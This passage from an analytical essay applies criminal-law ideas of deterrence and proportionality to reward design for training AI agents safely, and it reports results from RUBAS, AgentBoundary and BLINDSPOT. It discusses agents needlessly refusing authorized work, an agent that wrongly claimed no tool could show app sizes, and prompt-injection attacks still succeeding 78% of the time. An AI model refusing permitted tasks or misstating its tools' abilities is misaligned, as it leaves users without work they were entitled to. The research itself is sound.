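These weights work somewhat like Blackstone's ratio. In sensitive tasks, they penalize a complete failure to help as heavily as the worst score for tool use, and in benign tasks they penalize it six times as heavily.

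The team trained three models with GRPO, using eight attempts per task. Their risk score was the average failure rate on four safety benchmarks, and they measured usefulness by testing whether the models called the right functions.

| Model | Average risk, before → after | Usefulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% → 15.9% | 83.7% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% → 24.8% | 85.3% → 82.5% |
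| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% → 28.2% | 68.4% → 71.0% |

The two Qwen models became much safer but slightly less useful, while GLM became somewhat safer and slightly more useful. All three also did better on a test of whether models make things up when using tools. Some weaknesses don't show up in the averages. After training, Qwen3-14B no longer complied with any of AgentHarm's harmful requests, but attacks that put malicious instructions directly into its prompt still succeeded 78% of the time, down from 99%.

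A safety score alone can't reveal overdeterrence, because an agent that is unable to complete tasks also does little harm. A cruder training rule, which rewarded refusing harmful tasks and calling tools on the others, did almost as well as RUBAS on Qwen3-14B, with a risk of 26.4%. On GLM the same rule ruined the model, which scored 0 on usefulness, yet its measured risk was 24.6%, lower than the 28.2% achieved with RUBAS. The lowest risk in the comparison, 6.9%, came from another ruined version of GLM.

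When Loye and colleagues left helpfulness out of the reward, Qwen3-8B lost another 2.1 points of usefulness and became slightly safer. The effect may be small because helpfulness counted in only 353 of the 2,353 tasks. The checklists were also less reliable on those tasks. In a sample of 200, scores from GPT-5.1's checklists differed from scores from human-corrected checklists by an average of 0.07 on harmful tasks, 0.14 on benign ones and 0.19 on sensitive ones. The corrected checklists were generally stricter, which suggests that most of the errors were too lenient rather than wrongly penalizing the model.

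The team didn't measure needless refusal directly. A function-calling test shows whether an agent can still use its tools, but not whether it will finish an authorized job that looks dangerous.

One of their examples is close to the backup case. A user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a phone and free as much space as possible. Three of the agents trained by other methods deleted a camera app and a banking app. The RUBAS agent asked which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues credit it with detecting the risk of irreversible loss, but its written reasoning doesn't mention loss. It asked because it believed no tool could show how much space each app used, although the search tool had given the other agents that information. Asking before deleting a banking app is sensible, but a better agent would have checked the app sizes first and then proposed a list of apps to remove.

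### How often agents refuse needlessly

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, measured needless caution by building matched tasks that share the same tools and workflow. Some look risky but the agent has permission to do them, while others look routine but involve something forbidden. They tested 17 systems, including these:

| System | Completed risky-looking authorized tasks | Safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
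|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Some tasks probably went uncompleted because they were too difficult, not because the model refused them. But the uncensored Qwen completed more than twice as many as the standard version, so difficulty can't explain most of the standard version's failures. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorized tasks, which suggests that safety doesn't require so much caution. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, based on what the run has revealed. Across ten systems, it raised completion of authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on forbidden ones by 5.4.

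Needless refusal was less common in longer and less suspicious-looking work. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through conversations that averaged about 15 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both needless refusal (7%) and unsafe completion (2%), and Mistral Large 3 had the highest (33% and 58%). Across all 13 models, the two rates have a correlation of about 0.94, so models that refused too much also tended to comply too much. Weak models may be bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary.

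Models have much less trouble with plainly harmless requests. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), three older commercial models went ahead with a tool call on 93–99% of benign summarization requests, but also on 21–44% of harmful requests.

A model that refuses more doesn't necessarily have better judgment. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) strengthened the internal activity associated with refusal in five models. This nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. Refusing less doesn't guarantee usefulness either. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the explicit safety checks from MOSAIC, a small model refused fewer benign tasks, but its score on the ones it attempted fell from 0.61 to 0.42.

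If the backup agent asks its user a needless question, the user loses perhaps a minute, which is worth it to avoid a disaster. Users lose far more when an agent refuses most authorized work that looks risky, and they may replace it with an uncensored agent.

### A reason to stop halfway

Another concern in criminal law is that penalties may give offenders who have already started no reason to stop. A burglar who faces the same sentence for breaking a window as for emptying the house has no legal incentive to leave once he has broken the window. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. It depends on offenders knowing the penalties and comparing them, which many don't. An agent in training needn't know anything about its penalties, because the training algorithm compares them.

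The objection therefore applies to training at least as strongly as to law. Take a harmful task in which the agent should refuse without calling any tools. Suppose that its tool use and its reply each get either the best or the worst score, and that the checklist leaves arguments out. The simple rule and the RUBAS weights then give these rewards:

| What the agent does | Simple rule | RUBAS weights |
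|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 1 | +1 |
| Calls a forbidden tool, then refuses | 0 | −0.09 |
| Finishes the task | 0 | −1 |

The middle figure is $(-3 + 2.5)/5.5$. An agent that has made one forbidden call gains nothing by stopping under the simple rule, but gains a lot under the RUBAS weights. It still does best under those weights by never making a forbidden call, so the reward for abandonment doesn't encourage it to make one and then stop.

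The RUBAS reward can lose this property within a single dimension. If an agent violates an item that the checklist marks as non-negotiable, the whole dimension gets a penalty score, so an agent that has deleted one protected file may receive no further penalty for deleting nine others.

### Small risks and grave ones

Most people think a heavy sentence for a trivial offence is unjust because the offender doesn't deserve it. This argument for proportionality doesn't apply to training if desert doesn't. But penalties that ignore how serious an offence is also fail to steer people from worse conduct to better, and that is still a problem in training.

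Suppose that an agent makes eight attempts to free disk space. In two it asks the user first, in three it deletes temporary files at an expected loss of 0.01 units, and in three it deletes the unexamined folder at an expected loss of 1 unit. The developer could use the expected loss as the penalty or give every risky attempt the same "unsafe" label. After GRPO's adjustment, the scores are:

| Attempt | Penalty equal to expected loss | Safe-or-unsafe label |
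|---|---|---|
| Asks first | +0.79 | +1.73 |
| Deletes temporary files | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Deletes the unexamined folder | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The label discourages trivial risks as much as serious ones. Under the proportionate penalty, deleting temporary files scores nearly as well as asking first, which seems right.

This works only when attempts at the same task differ in how serious their risks are. If half the attempts at another task carry a risk of 0.01 units and the rest carry none, GRPO scores the two groups −1 and +1, just as it would if the risk were 1,000 units. A training set full of trivial risks would then push the agent toward needless caution, even if the judge had estimated each risk carefully. A developer can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation, or by setting the penalty to zero whenever the burden of preventing a risk outweighs the risk itself.
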